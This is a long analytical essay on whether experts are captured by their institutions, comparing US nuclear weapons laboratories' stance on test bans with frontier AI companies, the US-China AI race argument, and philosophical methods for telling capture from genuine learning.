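Clinton signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Burr describes the laboratories' support as "lukewarm" at best. According to Miller, their directors had called stewardship a calculated risk, with no guarantee of success. Although the laboratories had since changed their position, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267*, the record of a 1997 hearing, included the 1987 report that called for continued testing. It also included letters from the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos answering a senator's questions about the treaty. Burr attributes the defeat largely to Republican opponents, who forced a vote before Clinton had made a serious case for the treaty.

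### Becoming a weapons scientist

Gusterson was a peace activist before he became an anthropologist. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) explains that he was struck by how much he liked a Livermore scientist he had debated. He arrived in Livermore in 1987 and spent two and a half years on his research.

Many of the scientists Gusterson studied were Christians who were convinced that their work was moral, and a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, according to the University of California Press's summary of his book, *Nuclear Rites*. Few seem to have joined the laboratory out of enthusiasm for bombs. Gusterson told MIT News that it offered well-funded research and a good deal of freedom, without a university's constant grant applications or a company's restrictions.

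The laboratory's scientists justified their work morally as deterrence. DeWitt, who disagreed with them about testing, wrote that many of his colleagues sincerely believed they were building bombs so that nobody would ever use one. Liberals could accept this argument as easily as conservatives, so joining the laboratory didn't require anyone to change parties.

According to the Danny Reviews review of *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson saw the long security clearance process as a rite of passage, and secrecy created barriers even within families. A scientist with doubts about a particular weapon could discuss the details only with other people who worked on weapons. The laboratory's culture also drew attention to the machines and away from what they did to human bodies.

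Young designers completed their training through nuclear tests, where they learned the work and won standing among their colleagues. As Gusterson puts it, "people were tested as much as weapons". A ban would therefore have taken away both a source of data and the event by which designers recognised each other as experts.

This account explains convincingly how a workplace sustains a belief, but it is weaker evidence that a workplace creates one. Secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews instead of watching people at work, and he met the scientists after they had joined. People who thought building nuclear weapons was wrong had presumably not applied. He also found that scientists at Livermore were divided by age over the test ban, with the older ones most convinced that bombs had to be exploded to be properly tested. Young and old depended on the same budget, so it can't explain the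 division. The older scientists had seen more tests go wrong, and had also built their careers on testing.

### How the warnings turned out

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Clean bombs within seven years (Teller and Lawrence, 1957) | None by 1983 |
| The deterrent's credibility can't last long without tests (Batzel, 1978) | The laboratories have expressed high confidence for some thirty years without tests |
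| Designers' judgment may fade in three to five years (Miller and colleagues, 1987) | The laboratories still trust it, but the skills for major redesigns have withered |
| Rebuilt weapons can be reliable without tests (Kidder, 1987) | Confidence has lasted, but the government didn't adopt his method |

Every year the directors of the two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and of the engineering laboratory, Sandia, each tell the president whether the weapons need a nuclear test. So does the commander of the country's nuclear forces, who has a separate panel of advisers. Internal critics and teams from the other design laboratory first challenge the laboratories' findings. These assessments have continued to find no technical need for a test. Miller, who directed Livermore from 2006 to about 2011 and helped create the stewardship programme, now thinks the country has found the substitute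 for testing that he couldn't see in 1992.

If these assessments are right, the strongest of the old warnings was wrong. It came from Miller and colleagues, who wrote that further limits on testing would reduce confidence in the stockpile however well the country prepared. A weaker warning, that it would be dangerous to stop testing without an expensive substitute, has been neither confirmed nor refuted, because the government paid for the substitute.

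But the check is flawed because the laboratories still evaluate their own work. No one has detonated an aged warhead to test the computer predictions. Miller describes the assessments as expert judgment, not proof. He considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories and wants a thorough outside review, which was last done in 1999.

Scientists at Livermore were overconfident about their laser. Its former director predicted that by late 2012 it would achieve ignition, getting more energy out of a fusion reaction than the laser put in. A government report that year criticized the project because the laser's shots were producing less energy than simulations had predicted. The laser achieved ignition in December 2022, ten years late.

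Tests would not have settled the matter either. To be 95% sure that a warhead design fails less than 10% of the time, testers would need an unbroken run of n successes, where

0.9^n ≤ 0.05

That takes 29 tests of one design under one set of conditions. Even if the government had used all 15 tests allowed by the moratorium on a single design, one that failed one time in ten would have had a 21% chance of passing them all. Miller also says that the country never tested its weapons in a statistically meaningful way. Tests did produce surprises, and an article printed opposite DeWitt's defended testing as a constant reminder to designers that their calculations could be wrong.

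The moratorium appears to have held, though its future is less certain than it was. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that a different department tests warheads, and that officials' explanations didn't clarify the order. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that full tests would let rivals catch up with American knowledge.

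On September 30, 2026, the government set off an underground explosion in Nevada, which NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the laboratories, described as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the explosion to allegations that China is testing in secret. The laboratories' worry about decoupling has lasted longer than most of their other arguments against a ban.

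### Was it capture?

Two things in this history look like capture. The laboratories kept concluding that testing should continue, even as their reasons changed. They first cited clean bombs and Soviet cheating, then reliability, and by the 1980s also an X-ray laser meant to shoot down missiles. And when a director finally offered to manage without tests in return for money, it was years before anyone could use the new machines to show that this would work.

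Expertise explains part of this. The unexplained failures were real, and the end of the Cold War made the laboratories' job easier, because they only had to maintain old designs. Miller and colleagues had asked for better computers and a fusion laboratory in 1987, so the money bought tools they already thought useful. But Bradbury, Mark and Kidder were experts too, and they disagreed with the directors.

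Selection probably explains why there were so few dissenters, and institutional budgets best fit the timing of the change. Both explanations could hold even if everyone was sincere and nobody changed their mind after joining.

In 2025 Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, accused the laboratories of having a vested interest in the programme that replaced it. Miller's reply partly confirms that they do. He calculates that testing in 1985 cost the equivalent of about $1.65 billion, and warns that paying for it again would gut the present research programme. In 1983 DeWitt thought the laboratories' budgets made them favour tests, and Schneider thinks their budgets now make them oppose tests. Both may be right about the incentive, but nobody can tell from it whether a bomb will work.

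### What carries over to AI companies

| Feature | Weapons laboratories | Frontier AI companies | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges safety or reliability | Mostly the designers | Mostly the developers | Yes |
| Who has the evidence | People with clearances | Staff, and outsiders the company admits | Partly, since anyone can test a released model |
| How newcomers gain standing | Taking part in tests | Often, taking part in launches | Probably |
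| Ownership | A state monopoly | Private companies competing for customers | No |
| Personal financial stake | A salary | A salary and often shares | No |
| Limits on speaking out | Secrecy law | Mainly contracts | No |

Agnew told Mulkin that people trusted the national laboratories because their staff had "nothing personal to gain". He was right that the staff had no shares to profit from, but the laboratories still defended testing for more than thirty years. Taking equity away from AI safety staff would therefore leave much of the pressure on them in place.

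State ownership made the 1993 bargain possible. The government could forbid nuclear testing, the laboratories' central activity, and keep funding them, so their scientists could accept the ban without losing their jobs. An AI company that stopped releasing models would lose customers to competitors, and no government has offered to replace the lost income.

Secrecy law also made dissent harder. DeWitt could say very little about the new weapons he opposed, whereas Coxon could resign from Anthropic and explain his reasons to millions of people. But former AI researchers usually can't publish their company's internal test results, so outsiders may hear their concerns without being able to check them.

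The comparison is weakest on motive, because most weapons scientists hadn't joined to restrain the weapons programme. Their history therefore can't show what happens to people who join an AI company to make it safer. Kidder and DeWitt are closer to such people, and both kept disagreeing in public while working at Livermore. Kidder had the most influence when people outside the laboratory gave him access and an audience, as Congress did in 1987 and O'Leary did in 1993. An AI company's safety researchers would need a similar invitation from someone with the power to act on what they said.

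## Adoption of the national-security race argument

The race argument is that a safer developer or country must stay ahead because a worse one would otherwise get there first. Some of the best-known people in AI safety now argue against slowing down on the grounds that China would carry on without them. The weapons laboratories gave a similar reason for opposing a test ban, warning for years that the Soviet Union would cheat. An insider who accepts the race argument can fear AI as much as ever and still want her company to move faster. Critics often take this acceptance as a sign of capture, though the argument could also be correct.

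### The argument

Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever any one developer or country does.
2. The rival is close behind.
3. The rival would use it worse.
4. If the safer side slowed down, the rival wouldn't.
5. The safer side should therefore stay ahead.

The first premise may be weaker than it sounds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks) is mainly between American companies. If so, one government could slow it. But even some opponents of racing accept part of the premise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A slowdown would then only delay superintelligence,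 but a few extra years could matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe.

### How far behind China is

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave two reasons to expect a close race with China. China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build bigger data centres, and American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them.

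So far the United States has kept a large lead in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate from November 6, 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and should reach 141,000 by early 2028.

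Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one, compared with fourteen to one for single sites. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about eight times what Horinger has now and roughly a third of China's total.

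China's own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. American policy could narrow the gap sooner by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

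The gap between models is much smaller. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's V4 model three to six months behind in April 2026. These rough estimates use different methods, so they can't show that the gap is closing. Claims that China is close and that it is far behind may both be right, since the first are about models and the second about chips.

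### What China would do

Aschenbrenner supports the third premise by arguing that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. He cites the Chinese government's detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as reasons to take this seriously.

Rendall and colleagues think the fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner would reply that American courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have checked power for centuries. That is a good reason to prefer American control to Chinese control, but a much weaker reason to think that Americans would be better at keeping control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues also find that the Trump administration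 has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead could decide everything, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, calls the claim that China wouldn't slow down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition is real.

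China's published plans give Graylin some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the country's main AI blueprint doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government hasn't gathered its computing power into one place, as a serious state project would require. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were more focused on other contests, such as making models efficient. But the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies talk about building AGI, and Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would start racing once AI's power became obvious, but never claimed that it already had.

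The prediction could also help bring about what it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main complaint about his essay. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the White House's new AI plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. The plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance.

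The two governments have since begun to talk. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this wasn't in any written statement from the talks. The talks make a treaty look more plausible than it did in 2024, but they haven't shown whether China would match a slowdown, because the United States hasn't offered one.

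### What a lead is for

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on how dangerous racing is. Racing is the better choice when

fall in the rival's chance of winning × harm if it wins > rise in the chance of losing control of AI × harm of losing control

Suppose racing cuts China's chance of winning from 40% to 10%, but raises the chance that somebody loses control of AI from 10% to 20%. Racing is then worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be more than about a third as bad as losing control. If China would mostly match a slowdown, so that racing cuts its chance of winning by only 5 points, a Chinese victory would have to be more than twice as bad as losing control. These invented figures show how much the argument depends on the fourth premise. If China is more careless than the United States, slowing down could even raise the chance of losing control, in which case racing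 would reduce both risks.

Aschenbrenner responds to the danger by arguing that a lead gives the leader time to be careful. He imagines the leader pausing for six months during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to check that the systems are safe. That pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead and all of a lead of three to six months.

The national-security race argument supports caution as well as speed. People who believe that America's advantage in chips will give it a long lead over China should be willing to give up some of that lead for safety. A company's position is different, because its closest competitors are other American companies. Anthropic could be years ahead of China but only a week ahead of OpenAI. In that case, only an agreement or a law covering both companies would let Anthropic slow down for safety without losing its lead over OpenAI.

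### Three people who adopted it

Aschenbrenner came from the AI safety community. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked him to review a report on alignment by Carlsmith, using a form called *Alignment report reviewer questions*. In March 2023 he complained in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that far fewer people were working on alignment than outsiders thought, but he considered the problem solvable.

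He was already worried about China before the 2024 essay, so the essay didn't mark a sudden conversion to the race argument. In an earlier blog post, *Want to win the AGI race?*, he wrote that he didn't "want Xi Jinping Thought to rule the world" and feared global authoritarianism if China built AGI first. He advised solving alignment, partly because nobody would be able to deploy an AGI they couldn't control.

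His view of government did change. He had opposed heavy state involvement in technology, and says he applied the same thinking to AGI "until I joined an AI lab". By 2024 he expected the national-security state to take charge of building superintelligence, and thought it should, because the companies had weak security, ordinary commercial incentives and governance arrangements that had failed their first test. Working at OpenAI seems to have changed his mind, but this is hard to describe as capture by his employer, because OpenAI would have lost its independence under the policy he came to favor.

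According to Transformer, he launched an investment fund shortly after publishing the essay. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund can't have caused his main beliefs, since he held them before he had it, but it would give him a financial reason to keep them.

Amodei set out his version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, in which a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, keep key chips from its rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. Three months later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match the United States. He wrote that he wanted to prevent China from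 gaining military dominance, not to deny its people the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

This fits poorly with Anthropic's position in 2023 that rivals' dangerous models did not justify dangerous models of its own. But Amodei could defend chip controls without giving up that principle, because keeping chips from China lengthens the American lead, and a longer lead makes it easier to pause. Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision was harder to reconcile with the principle. Amodei had already favoured building quickly when he was at OpenAI, so his record shows less of a reversal than the company's.

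The change in language is clearer at the Center for AI Safety. Its 2023 statement on extinction compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2025 its director published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarised their view that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security".

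*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, and this threat would deter any country from trying. The paper also proposes keeping AI from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that states will compete and calls a moratorium on AI development "aspirational, but not a viable plan". But it rejects an all-out race. Hendrycks, one of its authors, told Lawfare that neither the United States nor China could count on a substantial lead. He and his co-authors warn that officials who feared losing the race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Hendrycks had already warned in 2023 that competition could select for dangerous AI, so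 his main concern stayed the same while his proposed remedy changed.

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety opened the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The institute's director is a Navy veteran who had worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and its chief operating officer had been acting commerce secretary. In *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Hendrycks called advanced AI "a national security technology". Five months later the Center organised the statement against Anthropic, so despite its new ties to Washington it evidently still didn't believe that an American company should win regardless of the consequences.

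### New names for the government institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and also assigned the center to assess rivals' AI systems.

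Politicians chose both names, so the names are weak evidence of what the staff believed. The British institute kept testing whether models might escape human control, and in 2026 it published embarrassing findings about American models. The new name may have protected that work by giving ministers a reason to fund it. It could also narrow the work over time, if staff learn they can get money to study hackers but not AI's effects on society.

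### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already sold to the military and supported most such uses, but it refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might give a foreign adversary access. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

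If Anthropic's leaders had used the race argument only to please officials, they would probably have dropped the limit that the most powerful officials in the field opposed. They kept it even though doing so hurt them. Amodei could also defend the limit by his own stated principles, having written in January that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies.

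The dispute is weaker evidence about the race argument itself, because Anthropic never abandoned that argument. Refusing two uses of its models didn't require it to build them more slowly. The refusal may also have pleased its staff and many of its customers, which would have offset some of the harm to the company.

### Why the argument spread

Belief, persuasion, money and closeness to security agencies could each have helped to spread the race argument, and each would leave different traces.

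| Explanation | What would favour it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief on good evidence | People held the view before it paid, and adjust it when facts about China change | Aschenbrenner feared China early, but public adjustments are rare |
| Rhetoric to persuade officials | People argue differently in private, or change their wording with the government | Both institutes lost "safety" from their names in 2025 |
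| Commercial interest | Companies draw opposite policies from the argument, each to its own benefit | Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants to block the sales |
| Capture by security institutions | People adopt the agencies' aims after working with them, even against their own | Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and the Center for AI Safety still opposes racing |

Commercial interest best explains the companies' lobbying. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentions China more than 30 times and uses competition with China as a reason to let companies train on copyrighted work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes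 how the same framing has encouraged Congress to give up domestic rules.

Money explains less of what safety-minded people believe. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but academics and officials with no shares in the company have also supported the controls. Some of these supporters had studied catastrophic risk. Jason Matheny, for example, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he served on a national-security commission on AI and in the Biden White House, where he helped lay the groundwork for the 2022 controls.

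His career also complicates the idea that security agencies captured the safety community. Transformer traces several of Washington's assumptions about AGI, including that it would arrive suddenly and give the winner lasting dominance, to a circle of researchers and funders that included Open Philanthropy. The influence ran in both directions, as it did between the Tennessee Valley Authority and the farm lobby. People who worried about AI persuaded officials that it was powerful, and the officials concluded that America had to have it first.

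Rhetoric probably played a part as well. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington. A safety advocate who wants stricter protection for model weights has an obvious reason to talk about Chinese spies. Someone who makes that case every week may come to believe more of it, as the debaters did.

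Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and is one of the race argument's most persistent critics, writes that the story of a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He thinks some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. He disputes the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance, so evidence that Chinese companies are building strong models doesn't refute him, though evidence of a secret state programme would.

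Coxon gave Axios a rare view from inside Anthropic, saying that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. He spoke tentatively, but he named the two together. OpenAI is not a repressive state, so a fear that covers both must come from something other than the nature of the Chinese government, perhaps distrust of anyone else who might win.

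An insider persuaded mainly by evidence about China should be able to say what would change her mind, which might be a verified Chinese commitment to slow down or a lead, in months, above which she would want her company to pause. She should also become somewhat more willing to slow down when she learns that China's new flagship data centre has a fourteenth of the capacity of America's largest. If she favours racing both when China is close, because there is no time to spare, and when China is far behind, because the lead must be protected, then facts about China probably have little influence on her view.

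## Telling capture from learning

Suppose a safety researcher joins an AI company with serious doubts about its safety plan, and two years later she thinks the plan will probably work. The company may have captured her, or she may have seen test results that would reassure anyone. She will sincerely give the same reasons in either case, and outsiders usually can't check them.

### Standards of proof

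Scholars of regulation have struggled with the same problem for decades. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) call their field's standards of evidence "rather low", and in *Conclusion* (2014), the final chapter of the same book, they call the weakness of the evidence an "open secret". Several generations of researchers found that agencies' decisions matched what industry wanted, but few could show that capture was the reason. The agency might have been representing people who wanted the same thing as the industry, or the public's interest might have coincided with the industry's.

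They think researchers can make qualified claims of capture from observation, without laboratory proof, using both statistics and qualitative evidence. They also urge researchers to name the mechanism. For example, an investigator could check the claim "She began softening ambiguous results after the launch team started reading her drafts" against the drafts, whereas "Anthropic's culture changed her" is too vague to check.

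The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* explains that lobbying is easy to observe, but influence is hard to detect because a researcher has to estimate what the regulator would have done without the lobbying. The study of patent examiners came close to such an estimate because the patent office assigned applications almost at random. The missing comparison for the safety researcher is what she would now believe if she had seen the same evidence without the salary, the shares or the colleagues.

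In the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak recalls that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from other causes, such as "plain old ideology". Psychologists can isolate one motive in an experiment, but he doubted that anyone could do this for real regulatory policy. He thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome.

He also warns against judging decisions by their results. A football team can fail at a play that was still the right one to try, and a policy can end badly although it was a reasonable bet. So neither a disaster nor a quiet year after a model's release would prove whether the researchers who approved it were captured or had judged well.

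Carpenter complained in ProMarket that society has never agreed on the warning signs of regulatory capture. He proposed an executive order with clear criteria, partly because officials tend to respond when someone reviews their decisions against a known standard. AI companies and their critics have not agreed on criteria either.

### How much a change of view shows

Bayes's rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two explanations:

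odds of capture after = odds of capture before × P(shift | capture) / P(shift | learning)

Here P(shift | capture) is the probability that the researcher would become more favourable to the company if it had captured her, and P(shift | learning) is the same probability if she had only followed the evidence. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.4, and that capture and learning seemed equally likely at the start. Then

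odds after = 1 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of capture, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that she learned something. Someone who initially thought learning four times as likely as capture would still favour learning, by 2 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the 0.4. If the company's internal evidence is so reassuring that 80% of honest researchers would come round, the shift is no evidence of capture. A critic who thinks the safety plan is bad will naturally expect few honest researchers to come round to it. That partly assumes the answer, because the researcher says she has learned something about whether the plan is bad.

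Suppose the researcher also reports that one of the company's main safeguards is much weaker than she had believed before joining. If a captured researcher would report this 10% of the time and an honest learner 40% of the time, and the two observations are otherwise unrelated, the odds of capture become 2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.5, making learning twice as likely as capture.

The calculation assumes that either capture or learning raised her confidence, though both could have contributed. She might have seen evidence that justified going from 30% to 40%, and then drifted to 50% because everyone at lunch was so sure. It would then be more useful to ask how much of the shift the evidence supports.

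### The expected-update rule

A rational person can expect her views to change, but she can't expect them to move, on average, in a direction she already knows. If she knew that next year's evidence would make her more confident, she would have reason to be more confident today. Written out, the rule is

E[P(H|E)] = P(H)

H is the claim that the company's safety plan is adequate, and P(H) is her confidence in it now. P(H|E) is her confidence after seeing some evidence E. The E outside the brackets means the average over everything she might see, weighted by how likely each possibility is.

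The rule follows from the way probabilities add up. If a test can either succeed or fail, then

P(H|success) × P(success) + P(H|failure) × P(failure) = P(H)

because the two terms on the left are the probability that H is true and the test succeeds, and the probability that H is true and the test fails. Together they cover every way in which H can be true.

Take a recruit who starts at 30% and thinks there is an even chance that what she sees inside will raise her to 50%. Disappointing evidence would then have to leave her at 10%, since

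0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

She may still be fairly sure of a small rise, as long as a fall would be larger. An 80% chance of ending at 35% and a 20% chance of ending at 10% also average 30%. So a slight rise in most recruits' confidence isn't suspicious in itself.

The rule is useful to the recruit herself. In *Reflection and disagreement*, Elga (2007) uses the word "guru" for an adviser to whom you would defer completely, and considers the case where the adviser is your own future self. Someone who expects to feel better about the company in a year should ask whether to defer to her future self in that way. If she expects good evidence to reassure her, she should be more confident already. If she expects to be reassured by her friendships at the company and her shares in it, she should trust her future opinion less and record her present one.

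Suppose the company hires 100 such recruits, and after a year their average confidence has risen from 30% to 50%. If each had seen separate evidence, about half would have risen to 50% and half fallen to 10%, leaving the average near 30%, typically within about two points. A rise of 20 points means something moved nearly all of them the same way.

The hundred recruits may all have seen the same surprise, such as a new method for detecting deception in models working far better than expected. In that case, they are no more informative than one recruit who got one piece of good news, which had an even chance of happening from the start.

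Their starting estimate of 30% could also have been badly calibrated, meaning that it didn't match how often such plans work. If they had learned about the company mainly from its fiercest critics, they may have been too pessimistic given what was already public. The rule implies only that the recruits couldn't have predicted the rise in their own estimate, so a better-informed observer might still have predicted it.

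Or the doubters may have left, as in the earlier example of the company that lost 40 recruits.

Surveys of several years' recruits would be much better evidence than a survey of one. If news is as likely to be good as bad, the chance of five good years in a row is

(1/2)^5 = 1/32

A shared surprise would therefore be a poor explanation for five rises in a row. Recruits could be badly calibrated each time, but each new group can learn from the earlier ones. If recruits know that four earlier groups went from 30% to 50%, and think evidence caused the change, they should arrive with confidence closer to 50%. If they still arrive at 30%, the company may have kept its surveys private, or the recruits may have attributed the earlier rises to capture and discounted them.

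Surveying several companies in the same year allows another comparison, though it doesn't multiply the evidence in this way, because news about AI reaches them all. Suppose recruits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each rate all three companies' plans when they arrive and again a year later. Good news about AI safety in general should raise every rating. If each group instead comes to think its own employer is the safest, at most one group is right. Each group does see evidence the others don't, but some of what recruits learn inside a company should disappoint them. If all three groups grew fonder of their own employer year after year, that would be hard to explain by learning alone.

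### Beliefs with suspect causes

The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed a similar pattern in his own profession. In 1961 he chose to do his graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which depend only on the meanings of words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he might believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

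A debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by pointing to its cause, as in "You only trust Anthropic because you work there."

Such arguments can't always succeed, because every belief has causes. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. He adds that he wouldn't know when David Hume was born if he had never studied philosophy, which is no reason to doubt the date. Likewise, if a researcher saw a reassuring test result only because she joined Anthropic, that is no reason to doubt her belief, because the job caused it by giving her evidence.

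White thinks that when learning of a belief's irrelevant cause does give someone reason to doubt it, the reason is something other than the cause itself, such as disagreement from other intelligent people. On this view, an insider should worry that well-informed outsiders reject her conclusion, but learning that people's opinions tend to match their employers' gives her no further reason to worry.

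Worsnip argues in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that disagreement among informed people is much more telling when their opinions match their interests. If they disagreed about a company's safety plan at random, the disagreement might show only that somebody had made a mistake. A match with their interests makes it more likely that those interests have biased the reasoning on both sides. He imagines a judge who says she follows only the plain meaning of the law but keeps finding that it supports her own politics. One such ruling could be a coincidence, but a long run of them is harder to excuse, especially if other judges show the same pattern.

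White advises people who discover a suspect cause of their belief to go back over the evidence. Worsnip replies that the second look may be as biased as the first, because people don't notice themselves favouring a convenient conclusion. The safety researcher described earlier, who double-checked only the alarming results, could go through her files again and still find that every reassuring result looked fine.

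#### Breaking your own standards

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, proposes a narrower test, which is that you should doubt a belief if its cause put you at risk of breaking your own standards of reasoning. He compares such a cause to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair a pilot's judgment while leaving her relaxed and confident. If a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, she should become much less sure of the result, even if it is correct.

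By this test, the researcher has reason to doubt her conclusions if her own rule is to check good and bad results equally hard and she learns that people in her position tend to break it. But Elga thinks the case is different if an influence changes the standards themselves. Even if she would have picked up other standards at Harvard, someone who reasons perfectly by the ones she picked up at Oxford has no reason to doubt her conclusions beyond the general sceptical worry that any set of standards might be wrong.

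That result is troubling for anyone worried about standards loosening gradually. NASA's engineers carefully applied each new standard for O-ring damage, but the problem was that the standard had loosened over time.

Schechter argues in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* that if you discover that your standards came from a source unconnected with the truth, you lose your explanation of why they should be reliable, and in ordinary cases you should become less confident. He says that believing God chose your standards by flipping coins should trouble you more than believing God gave you correct ones out of benevolence, even if you have always lived up to the standards you got. Similarly, a test for dangerous models deserves more trust if a company adopted it because it had caught real problems than if the company adopted it because the old test was delaying launches.

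#### Independent reasons for doubt

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) offers the most practical rule, which is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it.

She imagines volunteers in a study who read some data and become convinced that pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. The experimenters then email to say that they showed half the volunteers subliminal cues that distorted their reading of the data, and that they can't reveal which half. A volunteer can't reasonably use her belief that pet therapy works as evidence that she was in the half that saw no cues, so she has to become less confident in that belief. An experimenter knows that somebody could in theory have manipulated her too,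 but she has no particular reason to think so and can stay as confident in her own beliefs as she was.

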